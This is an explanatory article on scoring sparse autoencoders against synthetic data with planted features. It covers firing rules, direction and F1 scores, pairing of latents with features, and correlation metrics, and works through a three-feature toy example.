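# Scoring whether sparse autoencoder latents fire when their true features are active

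## What can be checked when the true features are known?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Each layer of a language model represents a piece of text as an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that rarely have a nameable meaning on their own. The SAE rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable property, such as the text being in Italian or quoting a price. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million directions, trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

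Researchers find it hard to tell whether the entries are the right ones for a real language model, because nobody has a list of the properties the model uses. They therefore also test SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose, so that they know the right answer for every input.

### Features, directions and superposition

"Feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) leaned towards counting as a feature any property of the input that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron, but warned against fixing a definition too early. SAEs rest on the paper's more definite account of how networks store features. In this account, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and each feature present adds its direction to the activation, scaled by the feature's strength.

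A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, whose possible number grows exponentially with the dimension. They called this superposition. Because the directions overlap, an activation that contains one feature also has a small component along many others, and anyone reading the activation has to distinguish these components from features that are actually present. This interference stays tolerable as long as few features are present at once.

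*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, whose strengths are never negative. If only one feature is present, its overlap with the other two is negative, so a readout that discards negative values recovers the feature exactly. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel and the activation is zero. An input with no features also gives zero, so no method can use the activation to tell the two inputs apart.

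Treating each feature as one direction is an approximation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

The true features of a language model remain unknown. Training sets the model's weights so that it predicts text well, but it doesn't produce a list of features. Researchers can't read the list off the neurons either, because superposition means that each neuron takes part in many features. They therefore rely on indirect evidence. Gao and colleagues, for instance, compiled 61 classification tasks for properties that they expected a good SAE to isolate, and conceded that the method relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes the whole field as dependent on such proxies.

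Reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. One common type of SAE accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the activations, but its learned directions came close to only 3 of the 3,200 true ones. Nobody could have noticed this mismatch without knowing the true features.

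### Planting the features

The recipe for such data is short. The experimenter fixes a set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$, each of length 1, and then builds every activation as

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, d_i + b .$$

Here $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, zero if the feature is absent, and $b$ is a bias, an offset that is the same for every input. The directions are the planted features. A planted feature's true activity is whether it is present on an input and how strongly, and the experimenter records both. The SAE trains only on the activations $a$, without access to the directions or strengths.

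Generators differ in how much of a real model's complexity they imitate. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present on an average input. Some features are common, but most are rare. Many are arranged in hierarchies where a child feature can appear only with its parent, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Korznikov and colleagues used a simpler design of 3,200 independent features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) mostly used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 present at a time.

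All of these generators are built with features as straight directions, which is the assumption SAEs depend on. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call theirs a lower-bound test, because an SAE design that fails it is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is weaker evidence, because the experimenter has to guess how many features a language model has, how often they occur together and how much they overlap, and real activations may contain structure that nobody has thought to include.

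### The autoencoder and its firing rules

An SAE computes two things in turn:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It subtracts a learned bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation and multiplies the result by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which has one row for each latent, or hidden unit, of the SAE. Multiplying by a latent's row measures how far the activation extends along that row, and adding the latent's own bias from $b_{\text{enc}}$ gives its raw score. The function $\sigma$ then keeps some raw scores and sets the rest to zero. A latent fires on an input when its entry in the output $f$ is above zero.

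The right-hand equation is the decoder. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of latent $j$, and the reconstruction $\hat a$ is the bias plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's output. Training pushes $\hat a$ towards $a$ while keeping few latents firing, either through a penalty or through $\sigma$.

Four versions of $\sigma$ recur in the literature:

- ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones as they are, so any positive score counts as firing.
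- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, brought to SAEs, gives each latent a positive threshold, sets every score below it to zero and passes scores above it unchanged.
- TopK, the rule in the GPT-4 work of Gao and colleagues, keeps the *k* largest scores on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the *n* × *k* largest scores across a batch of *n* inputs, so that one input can use more latents than another; after training, a single fixed threshold takes over.

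TopK and BatchTopK let the experimenter directly set L0, the average number of active latents per input. With the other two rules, the experimenter has to tune L0.

### A fixed direction and a value on every input

A latent's decoder direction and its output can be right or wrong separately. The direction is a vector that is fixed once training ends, while the output is a number that the encoder computes for each input. Steering a model by adding the latent's direction to the activations depends on the direction, whereas using the latent to flag inputs that have some property depends on the output. Shi and colleagues make the same division for artificial data, treating the alignment of directions and the recovery of strengths as tests of different parts of what an SAE is supposed to have found.

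Directions are the easier part to score. The usual measure, here called the direction score, appears in papers as the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took it over from independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals. It pairs each learned direction with a planted one and averages how well the pairs line up. With $w_j$ for the decoder direction of latent $j$, $L$ latents and $N$ planted features, it is

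$$\text{direction score} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)}\; \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|\langle w_j, d_i\rangle|}{\|w_j\|\,\|d_i\|} ,$$

where $M$ ranges over all ways of pairing latents with features one to one. Each term is the absolute cosine of the angle between two directions: 1 if they lie on the same line, 0 if they are perpendicular. Because it is a cosine, the lengths of the vectors do not matter, and the absolute value makes a direction and its exact opposite count as the same. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. On data with 16 planted features in 8 dimensions, Song and colleagues reported 0.97 for a TopK SAE and 0.63 for a plain ReLU one.

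The meaning of the score depends on how latents are paired with features. SynthSAEBench recommends SAEs of 4,096 latents for its 16,384 planted features, so one-to-one pairing gives only 4,096 pairs, and the other 12,288 features do not lower the score. Korznikov and colleagues dropped the one-to-one condition. They found the decoder direction nearest to each planted feature and counted the features for which the cosine was above 0.8, which allows one latent to match two similar features.

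Neither calculation uses the activations or the encoder. Replacing every row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ with random numbers would make the latents fire at random moments but leave the direction score unchanged. Shuffling the columns of the decoder, so that each latent's firings switched on some other latent's direction, would also leave the score unchanged, because each true feature would be paired with the same column in its new position. Papers sometimes use the same name for different scores. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, also use "MCC" for a correlation between outputs and true strengths across many inputs, which does depend on the encoder.

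### Three features in a plane

A small example shows the two parts coming apart, with arithmetic that fits on the back of an envelope. Plant three features in two dimensions, all of length 1:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

There is no bias. Five inputs occur equally often: no features, $d_1$ alone, $d_2$ alone, $d_3$ alone, and $d_1$ together with $d_2$. Every feature present has strength 1.

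Suppose the SAE has three latents whose decoder directions are exactly $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, the best directions it could have. Each latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction, both biases are zero, and the firing rule is JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.9. A latent's raw score is then the dot product of the activation with its planted feature. On the input $d_3$, for example, latent 1 has a raw score of 0.6, latent 2 has 0.8, and latent 3 has 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so only latent 3 clears the threshold.

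| Input | Activation | True strength of d1, d2, d3 | Raw score of latents 1, 2, 3 | Output of latents 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| d1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0.6 | 1, 0, 0 |
| d2 | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.8 | 0, 1, 0 |
| d3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| d1 + d2 | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1.4 | 1, 1, **1.4** |

Latents 1 and 2 are right on all five inputs, in both firing and strength. Latent 3 is right on four but wrong on $d_1 + d_2$, where its feature is absent. It picks up 0.6 from $d_1$ and 0.8 from $d_2$, for a total of 1.4. This is well over the threshold, so the latent fires, and more strongly than it does on the one input where it should. The decoder then adds 1.4 times $d_3$ to a sum that was already correct, so $\hat a$ is (1.84, 2.12) when the activation is (1, 1).

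The direction score for this SAE is 1, the highest possible. Pairing each latent with its own feature gives three cosines of 1, and no other pairing scores as high. For instance, swapping the partners of latents 2 and 3 would give cosines of 1, 0.8 and 0.8.

Changing the firing rule does not fix latent 3. Under plain ReLU, it would fire on every input except the empty one. Lowering the encoder biases to −0.9 would restore the firing pattern in the table, but it would also shrink the strengths, a problem Rajamanoharan and colleagues identified when they argued for JumpReLU. For example, latent 3 would output 0.1 on $d_3$, where the true strength is 1. TopK with *k* = 1 does worst on the combined input. Latent 3 has the highest score there, 1.4, so it would fire instead of the two latents whose features are present.

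Judging whether a latent fired correctly requires a record of which features went into each input. The activation (1, 1) is the sum of $d_1$ and $d_2$ at strength 1, but it is also exactly 0.25 of $d_1$ plus 1.25 of $d_3$, another combination of two features. Someone who had only the activation and the three correct directions could not tell which combination produced it, or whether latent 3 was right to fire. The experimenter's record shows that $d_3$ was left out, so latent 3's firing is a mistake.

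Features overlap more in the two-dimensional example than in SynthSAEBench, where a planted feature's closest neighbour has an absolute cosine of about 0.15 on average, compared with 0.8 between $d_2$ and $d_3$. But a SynthSAEBench input has about 34 features present instead of two, so many small overlaps can add up as the two large ones did in the example. Half of latent 3's firings in the example are wrong, and no choice of encoder row or threshold would fix this, because $d_3$ lies inside the square whose corners are the other four inputs.

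## How are a latent's firings scored as right or wrong?

An experimenter scores a latent's firings by picking the planted feature the latent is supposed to track and comparing the two on each input. For latent 3 in the three-feature example, the natural choice is $d_3$, because the latent's decoder direction is exactly $d_3$. Each input then falls into one of four groups.

| | Feature present | Feature absent |
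|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Latent does not fire | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Three scores follow from the counts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} .$$

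Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. For example, a latent that fires on every input has a recall of 1, so the ordinary average of its precision and recall is at least 0.5 even if the feature is very rare. Its F1 for a very rare feature is close to zero. Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, part of the documentation for the open-source library SAELens, gives the same formulas.

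Latent 3 fires correctly on $d_3$, wrongly on $d_1 + d_2$ and not at all on the other three inputs, none of which contains its feature. So TP = 1, FP = 1, FN = 0 and TN = 3, which gives a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2/3. Latents 1 and 2 make no mistakes, so they score 1 on all three metrics.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the size of the output instead of a yes-or-no decision. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen input with the feature gets a higher output than a randomly chosen input without it, with a tie counting as half:

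$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0} \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{present}} \;\sum_{y \,\in\, \text{absent}} \Big( \mathbf{1}[f(x) > f(y)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) = f(y)] \Big) .$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of inputs with and without the feature, $f(x)$ is the latent's output on input $x$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An AUC of 1 means every input with the feature ranks above every input without it, and an output unrelated to the feature gets about 0.5. Latent 3 outputs 1 on $d_3$ and 0, 0, 0 and 1.4 on the rest. Its output on $d_3$ is higher than three of the other four, so its AUC is 0.75.

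Ties matter more for SAEs than for most classifiers, because a latent's output is exactly zero on most inputs. A latent that never fires wrongly but misses half of its feature's appearances has an AUC of 0.75, because the missed appearances tie with all the inputs where the feature is absent. Latent 3 has the same AUC but fires too often, so precision and recall are needed to tell the two apart.

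### Rare features

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which a latent is right, is a common score for classifiers but close to useless here because features can be very rare. In SynthSAEBench, the rarest features are present on 0.05% of inputs, or 500 in a million. Suppose a latent fires on all 500 inputs that contain such a feature, and also fires by mistake on 0.05% of the rest, which is about another 500. The latent is right on 99.95% of inputs, even though half of its firings are wrong. A latent that never fires has the same accuracy.

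The general relation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + q\,(1 - p)} ,$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs that contain the feature, $r$ is the recall, and $q$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of inputs without the feature on which the latent fires. When $p$ is small, precision depends on how $q$ compares with $p$, and a false-alarm rate that looks tiny in itself can be too high. For a precision of 0.9 on the 0.05% feature, a latent with full recall could afford only one false firing in about 18,000 inputs.

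Wrong firings also barely lower AUC when the feature is rare. The latent with 500 correct and 500 wrong firings has an output above zero on every input with the feature and exactly zero on 99.95% of the others, so its AUC is at least 0.9995. In a milder case, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic-regression probe, a simple classifier that learns from the correct labels, for each of the 4,096 most common features in SynthSAEBench. The probes averaged 0.9998 for accuracy and 0.9999 for AUC, but 0.974 for F1. Only about 25 of those 4,096 features are present on an average input, so a classifier that always answered "absent" would have an accuracy of about 99.4%.

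Some tests avoid the imbalance by using equal numbers of inputs with and without the feature. Chanin, who audited the benchmarks that researchers use to rank SAEs, did this when he built artificial versions of one of them. Each classification task had up to 1,500 test inputs with the feature and 1,500 without it. Accuracy is informative on a balanced set, but it doesn't show how often the latent's firings would be false in ordinary use. A latent with full recall and a 1% false-alarm rate is 99.5% accurate on balanced data, but if the feature is present in 0.05% of natural inputs, about 95% of the latent's firings on them would be false.

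### The cut-off

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count a latent as firing whenever its output is above zero. The alternative is to choose a cut-off for each latent, usually the one that gives the highest F1, and ignore outputs below it.

The same encoder can score very differently under the two rules. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.9, the rule used in the example so far, latent 3 has an F1 of 2/3. With the threshold at 0, which is plain ReLU, it fires on every input except the empty one. Only one of its four firings is right, so its precision drops to 1/4 and its F1 to 0.4. Latents 1 and 2 each now fire on $d_3$ as well as on the two inputs that contain their own feature, so their precision drops to 2/3 and their F1 to 0.8. The average F1 of the three latents is 0.667.

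Scoring the ReLU outputs with a tuned cut-off raises the average F1 from 0.667 to 0.889 without any change to the SAE. Latent 1 outputs 1 on both inputs that contain $d_1$ and 0.6 on $d_3$, so any cut-off between 0.6 and 1 separates them. For latent 2, the cut-off must be between 0.8 and 1. Both latents return to an F1 of 1. No cut-off raises latent 3's F1 above 2/3, because its highest output is on the wrong input, and any cut-off that excludes that input also excludes $d_3$.

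AUC behaves like the tuned score. Latent 3 has an AUC of 0.75 under either firing rule, and latents 1 and 2 have an AUC of 1 even under ReLU, despite their false alarms.

The right cut-off depends on what the latent is for. Someone who wants to flag inputs can set their own cut-off, and the tuned score measures how well they could do. Someone who reads the list of active latents as a description of the input needs the score at zero, because every false firing adds a wrong entry. Chanin similarly points out that a probe trained on an SAE's latents can learn its own threshold for each latent, so a benchmark built on such probes doesn't penalize latents for firing too often. F1 at zero does penalize this, and it therefore responds strongly to L0, because SAEs with more active latents tend to gain recall and lose precision.

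A cut-off tuned on one sample partly fits chance patterns in that sample, especially when the feature appears only a few dozen times, so the experimenter should choose the cut-off on one set of inputs and score it on another.

### Averaging over latents, features or firings

A published score is an average over an SAE's thousands of latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute precision, recall and F1 for each latent, then average each metric across all latents. In the example, the JumpReLU SAE's latents have F1 scores of 1, 1 and 2/3, so its mean F1 is 0.889.

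Another method pools the counts across latents before computing precision, recall and F1. The three latents have five correct firings between them, one false one and no misses, so pooled precision is 5/6, pooled recall is 1, and pooled F1 is 10/11, or 0.909. This is close to the mean F1 per latent because the features occur about equally often. Pooling gives every firing the same weight, so common features dominate the score. In SynthSAEBench, the most common feature is set to occur 800 times as often as the rarest, on 40% of inputs against 0.05%. If one latent tracks the most common feature perfectly, and 800 others each track one of the rarest features with full recall and a precision of one half, the mean F1 per latent is about 0.67, because nearly all the latents have an F1 of 2/3. The pooled F1 is 0.8, because half of all the correct firings come from the one perfect latent.

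Dead latents, which never fire on any input in the test set, have undefined precision because the formula divides zero by zero. An experimenter can leave them out of the mean or score them as zero. Adding one dead latent to the three in the example leaves the mean F1 at 0.889 if it is excluded and lowers it to 0.667 if it is scored as zero. Excluding dead latents hides wasted capacity, so a mean that does this needs to be reported with the number of dead latents. SynthSAEBench reports that number separately, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that dead latents caused one SAE design's scores to drop when they trained it with few latents active.

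Averaging over latents also says nothing about features that no latent tracks. Replace the example's SAE by three copies of latent 1. Each copy fires exactly when $d_1$ is present, so the mean F1 over latents is a perfect 1, although $d_2$ and $d_3$ have no latent of their own. SynthSAEBench has a companion score for this, uniqueness:

$$\text{uniqueness} = \frac{\text{number of different features that the latents pair with}}{\text{number of latents}} .$$

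For the three copies it is 1/3. Several latents can also divide one feature between them. If two latents each fire on a different half of a feature's appearances and never elsewhere, each has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 2/3. Together they fire on every appearance of the feature, but scoring each latent separately doesn't show this.

Averaging over features instead of latents, and using the best latent's score for each feature, lowers the mean when features are missing. The three copies of latent 1 score 1 on $d_1$ and 0 on $d_3$. They score 0.5 on $d_2$ because they fire on one of the two inputs that contain it, $d_1 + d_2$, and on one input that does not. The mean is 0.5 instead of 1.

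If F1 is averaged over features instead of latents, an SAE smaller than the set of features is penalized for the features it misses. Chanin's audit includes an oracle, an artificial SAE with 4,096 latents whose decoder directions are the first 4,096 planted directions and whose outputs are the true strengths. Its F1 averaged over latents is 1 by construction, even though it leaves out 12,288 features. Averaged over all 16,384 features, with the missing ones counted as zero, it would score 0.25, and no SAE of that size could do better if each latent tracks a single feature. The average over features therefore depends on how many latents there are as well as how good they are, while the average over latents measures only how good they are. A reader who sees only "F1" can't tell which average was used.

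### Choosing the feature that a latent should track

Each latent's partner was obvious in the example, but it usually isn't for a trained SAE, because a decoder direction seldom lies exactly along any planted direction. The choice of partner can change F1 more than anything else in the calculation.

One rule pairs by direction. Each latent $j$ gets the planted feature whose direction is closest to its decoder direction:

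$$i^*(j) = \arg\max_i \; |\langle w_j, d_i \rangle| ,$$

with both vectors scaled to length 1. The other rule pairs by activity: each latent gets the feature whose presence or strength best matches the latent's outputs over many inputs, as measured by a correlation or by F1 itself. The direction rule never looks at the encoder, and the activity rule never looks at the decoder.

SynthSAEBench uses the direction rule, though descriptions of it differ. The equation above comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's paper. The benchmark's documentation mentions only a "best-matching" feature, and Chanin's audit calls it the "best-correlated" one, which readers could easily take to mean a correlation between activations. The equation is the better guide because the audit presents the score as SynthSAEBench's own. The direction rule lets several latents share a feature, unlike the one-to-one pairing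 used for the direction score.

The two rules can give very different results for an SAE with a shuffled decoder. Suppose an SAE has the same encoder as the three-latent example, with its JumpReLU threshold of 0.9, but its decoder columns are shifted by one place, so that latent 1 adds $d_2$ to the reconstruction, latent 2 adds $d_3$ and latent 3 adds $d_1$. Every latent fires on the same inputs as in the original example.

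| Latent | Fires on | Decoder direction after the shuffle | F1, paired by direction | F1, paired by activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1, d1 + d2 | d2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | d2, d1 + d2 | d3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | d3, d1 + d2 | d1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Mean | | | 0.333 | 0.889 |

Under the activity rule, latents 1 and 2 are still paired with the features they track. So is latent 3, whose output has a correlation of 0.43 with the strength of $d_3$ and 0.30 with each of the others. The mean F1 is therefore the same as before the shuffle. The direction score is still 1, but under the direction rule latent 1 is scored against $d_2$. It fires on one of the two inputs with $d_2$ and once when $d_2$ is absent, for an F1 of 0.5. Latent 2 never fires when $d_3$ is present, so its F1 is 0.

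The shuffled SAE is badly broken because it turns the input $d_1$ into $d_2$. F1 with direction pairing detects this fault, but F1 with activity pairing misses it completely. However, the 0.333 would mislead someone who only wants to detect features, since nothing is wrong with the shuffled SAE's encoder. Chanin describes the SynthSAEBench score as a measure of how well the encoder fires the correct features at the correct times. More exactly, it tests whether each latent's encoder and decoder correspond to the same feature. His audit also applied a shuffled decoder to an SAE trained on a real language model, and three of the six benchmarks did not distinguish it from the original.

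Pairing by direction becomes unstable when a latent's direction lies between those of two features. In the example, the direction (1, 3) makes the same angle with $d_2$ as with $d_3$. A latent that fires on only the two inputs containing $d_2$ has an F1 of 1 if its direction tilts very slightly from (1, 3) towards $d_2$, and an F1 of 0 if it tilts as slightly towards $d_3$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that training an SAE with fewer latents than there are features encourages it to mix several features in one latent, so in-between directions are likely in practice.

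Pairing by activity has a different weakness. It searches thousands of features for the best match and can find one by luck. Suppose a latent in SynthSAEBench fires once, at random, in a sample of 1,000 inputs. An average input contains about nine of the 12,288 rarest features. Each of these has roughly even odds of appearing nowhere else in the sample, so at least one almost certainly occurs on that input alone. The latent then matches that feature with an F1 of 1, although it has learned nothing. A larger sample makes such coincidences much less likely, and pairing on one sample and scoring on another keeps them from raising the score. The direction rule avoids this problem because the directions do not depend on the sample.

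### Board games, where the directions are unknown

Direction pairing is possible only if the experimenter planted the directions. Earlier work used a setting where people know which properties hold on each input but not how the network represents them. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), trained SAEs on the activations of small language models that play chess and Othello. The moves so far determine the board position, so a short program can check whether, say, a knight stands on f3 or one piece pins another. The researchers called these facts board state properties and treated them as the features a good SAE should find.

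Their coverage score pairs by activity and tunes the cut-off. For latent $i$ and a number $t$ between 0 and 1, let the latent count as firing when its output $f_i$ exceeds the fraction $t$ of $f_i^{\max}$, the largest output it reaches on the dataset. Each combination of a latent and a cut-off is then a classifier, and it has an F1 for every property. Coverage keeps the best F1 for each property and averages over the set $G$ of properties:

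$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \; \max_{i,\,t} \; F_1\big(\mathbf{1}[f_i > t\, f_i^{\max}];\, g\big) .$$

In the three-feature example, with the planted features as the properties, coverage is 0.889. It is also 0.889 for the plain ReLU version, whose mean F1 at a cut-off of zero is 0.667, and for the version with the shuffled decoder. Coverage is 0.5 for three copies of latent 1.

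Common properties raise coverage whether or not the SAE has learned anything. A latent that fires on every position has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the property's frequency, so its F1 is 0.75 for a property that holds on 60% of positions. Coverage can also understate what an SAE has learned. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the positions where a property holds, and nowhere else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so the property contributes an F1 of only 0.18 to the average.

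The board reconstruction score deals with this second problem. It uses only latents that predict some property with high precision. On each position, the properties that the active high-precision latents indicate make up a predicted board, and the score is that board's F1 against the real one. If no high-precision latent is active, the score is zero. With the ten latents, one is active whenever the property holds, so the prediction is always right. Karvonen and colleagues chose this procedure because a person can follow it, and they stress that other ways of recovering the board from the latents may give qualitatively different results.

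Neither score has a known maximum, because a chess model may not represent every property on the researchers' list, or may represent some of them in a form that no single latent could match. A score below 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a latent made a mistake, as an F1 below 1 does with planted features. A companion post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, notes that an SAE that reconstructs the model's activations faithfully might still have a coverage well below 1, so it compares the scores with baselines. SAEs trained on the game models scored far higher than SAEs trained on copies of the same models with random weights, which is evidence that the first group had picked up something the models had learned. The same procedure applied directly to the neurons in one layer of the Othello model, without an SAE, also did quite well, so part of a high coverage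 on that model may come from information that its individual neurons already carry.

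## How is the strength of a latent's response scored?

Precision, recall and F1 treat a latent's output as a yes or a no. The decoder uses the actual number, because it multiplies the latent's direction by it, so a latent can fire on exactly the right inputs and still add too much or too little of its feature. The usual check is the Pearson correlation between the latent's output $f_j(x)$ and the feature's true strength $c_i(x)$ over many inputs $x$:

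$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_x \big(f_j(x) - \bar f_j\big)\big(c_i(x) - \bar c_i\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_x \big(f_j(x) - \bar f_j\big)^2 \; \sum_x \big(c_i(x) - \bar c_i\big)^2}} .$$

The bars denote averages over all inputs, including those where the feature is absent and its true strength is zero. The correlation is 1 if the latent's output rises linearly with the true strength, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. It is undefined for a dead latent, whose output never varies.

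In the three-feature example with the JumpReLU threshold of 0.9, latent 3 outputs 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1.4, an average of 0.48. Its feature has strengths 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, an average of 0.2. The input $d_3$ adds 0.416 to the numerator, the three inputs where the latent outputs 0 add 0.288 in total, and the false firing on $d_1 + d_2$ subtracts 0.184, which gives 0.52. The denominator is $\sqrt{1.808 \times 0.8} = 1.203$, so the correlation is 0.43. Latents 1 and 2 match their features exactly, so each has a correlation of 1.

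To measure the quality of an encoder, O'Neill and colleagues average the absolute correlations over matched pairs:

$$\text{strength correlation} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |\rho_{ij}| .$$

Here $M$ is the one-to-one pairing of features with latents that the Hungarian algorithm finds, or an approximation that takes less compute when the numbers of features and latents differ. The example SAE scores (1 + 1 + 0.43)/3, or 0.81. Like F1 with activity pairing, the score would not change if the decoder were shuffled.

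### Three scores called MCC

Papers usually report this average as MCC, for mean correlation coefficient, but they use the same letters for other things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use them for the direction score. In statistics, MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) dates to 1975 and traces to Karl Pearson's phi coefficient. It compares firing with presence and ignores strength:

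$$\text{Matthews} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} .$$

All three can be computed for the example SAE, and they disagree.

| Meaning of "MCC" | What it compares | Example SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Direction score (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | Decoder directions with planted directions | 1 |
| Strength correlation (O'Neill and colleagues) | Outputs with true strengths, over inputs | 0.81 |
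| Matthews coefficient, averaged over latents | Firing with presence, over inputs | 0.87 |

The Matthews coefficient is the Pearson correlation between two records of zeros and ones, one for whether the latent fired and one for whether the feature was active. Latent 3 scores 0.61 on it but only 0.43 when the correlation uses strengths, because its false firing is stronger than its correct one. For a rare feature, the Matthews coefficient is close to the square root of precision times recall, so a latent with full recall and half its firings wrong scores about 0.71. Its F1 is 0.67.

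O'Neill and colleagues also apply their formula to the dictionary, where it gives the correlation between the entries of two vectors. This correlation is the cosine between the vectors after each vector's average entry is subtracted from its entries, and the subtraction matters when the vectors have few dimensions. In the example, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0, but the correlation between their entries is −1.

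Several papers credit the activation version to *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016), by Hyvärinen and Morioka. Methods for independent component analysis (ICA) can't recover the order, sign or scale of the signals they separate, so a score that ignores all three suits the problem. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) also uses the score without ground truth, by correlating the outputs of two models trained from different random starts.

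With planted data, the experimenter knows the scale and sign of every strength, so a score that ignores them discards known information. O'Neill and colleagues draw strengths from a normal distribution centred on zero, so half are negative, but a ReLU latent can't output a negative number. Even if it outputs every positive strength exactly and zero otherwise, its correlation with the true strengths on their standard data (3 of 16 features present) is only about 0.73.

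### What a high correlation can hide

Most of the variation in a rare feature's strength is the jump from absent to present. Consider a latent that outputs the same constant whenever its feature is present and zero otherwise, so that it carries no information about strength. Its correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{(1-p)\,\mu^2}}} ,$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs with the feature, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its strength when present. In SynthSAEBench, mean strengths run from 5 down to 4 and the standard deviations are typically around 0.5. With a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the constant latent scores 0.994 for a rare feature. The score is more informative when strengths vary more. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, drew them evenly between 0 and 1, and there the same latent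 would get about 0.85 for a feature present on a tenth of inputs.

A second correlation, computed only on inputs where the feature is present, fixes this. If the latent misses some of those inputs, its zeros there make the correlation partly measure detection again, so it is cleaner to use only the inputs where the latent correctly fires and measure the misses with recall. The table gives both correlations for hypothetical latents, each tracking a feature that appears on 0.05% of inputs, with a mean strength of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when present.

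| What the latent outputs | Correlation, all inputs | Correlation, correct firings | F1 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true strength | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The true strength minus 1, when present | 0.9995 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 4.5 when present | 0.994 | undefined | 1 |
| The true strength plus random error of spread 0.9, when present | 0.98 | 0.49 | 1 |
| The true strength, but misses half the appearances | 0.71 | 1 | 0.67 |
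| The true strength, plus ten false firings of 0.5 for each correct one | 0.94 | 1 | 0.17 |
| The true strength plus 2, on every input | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

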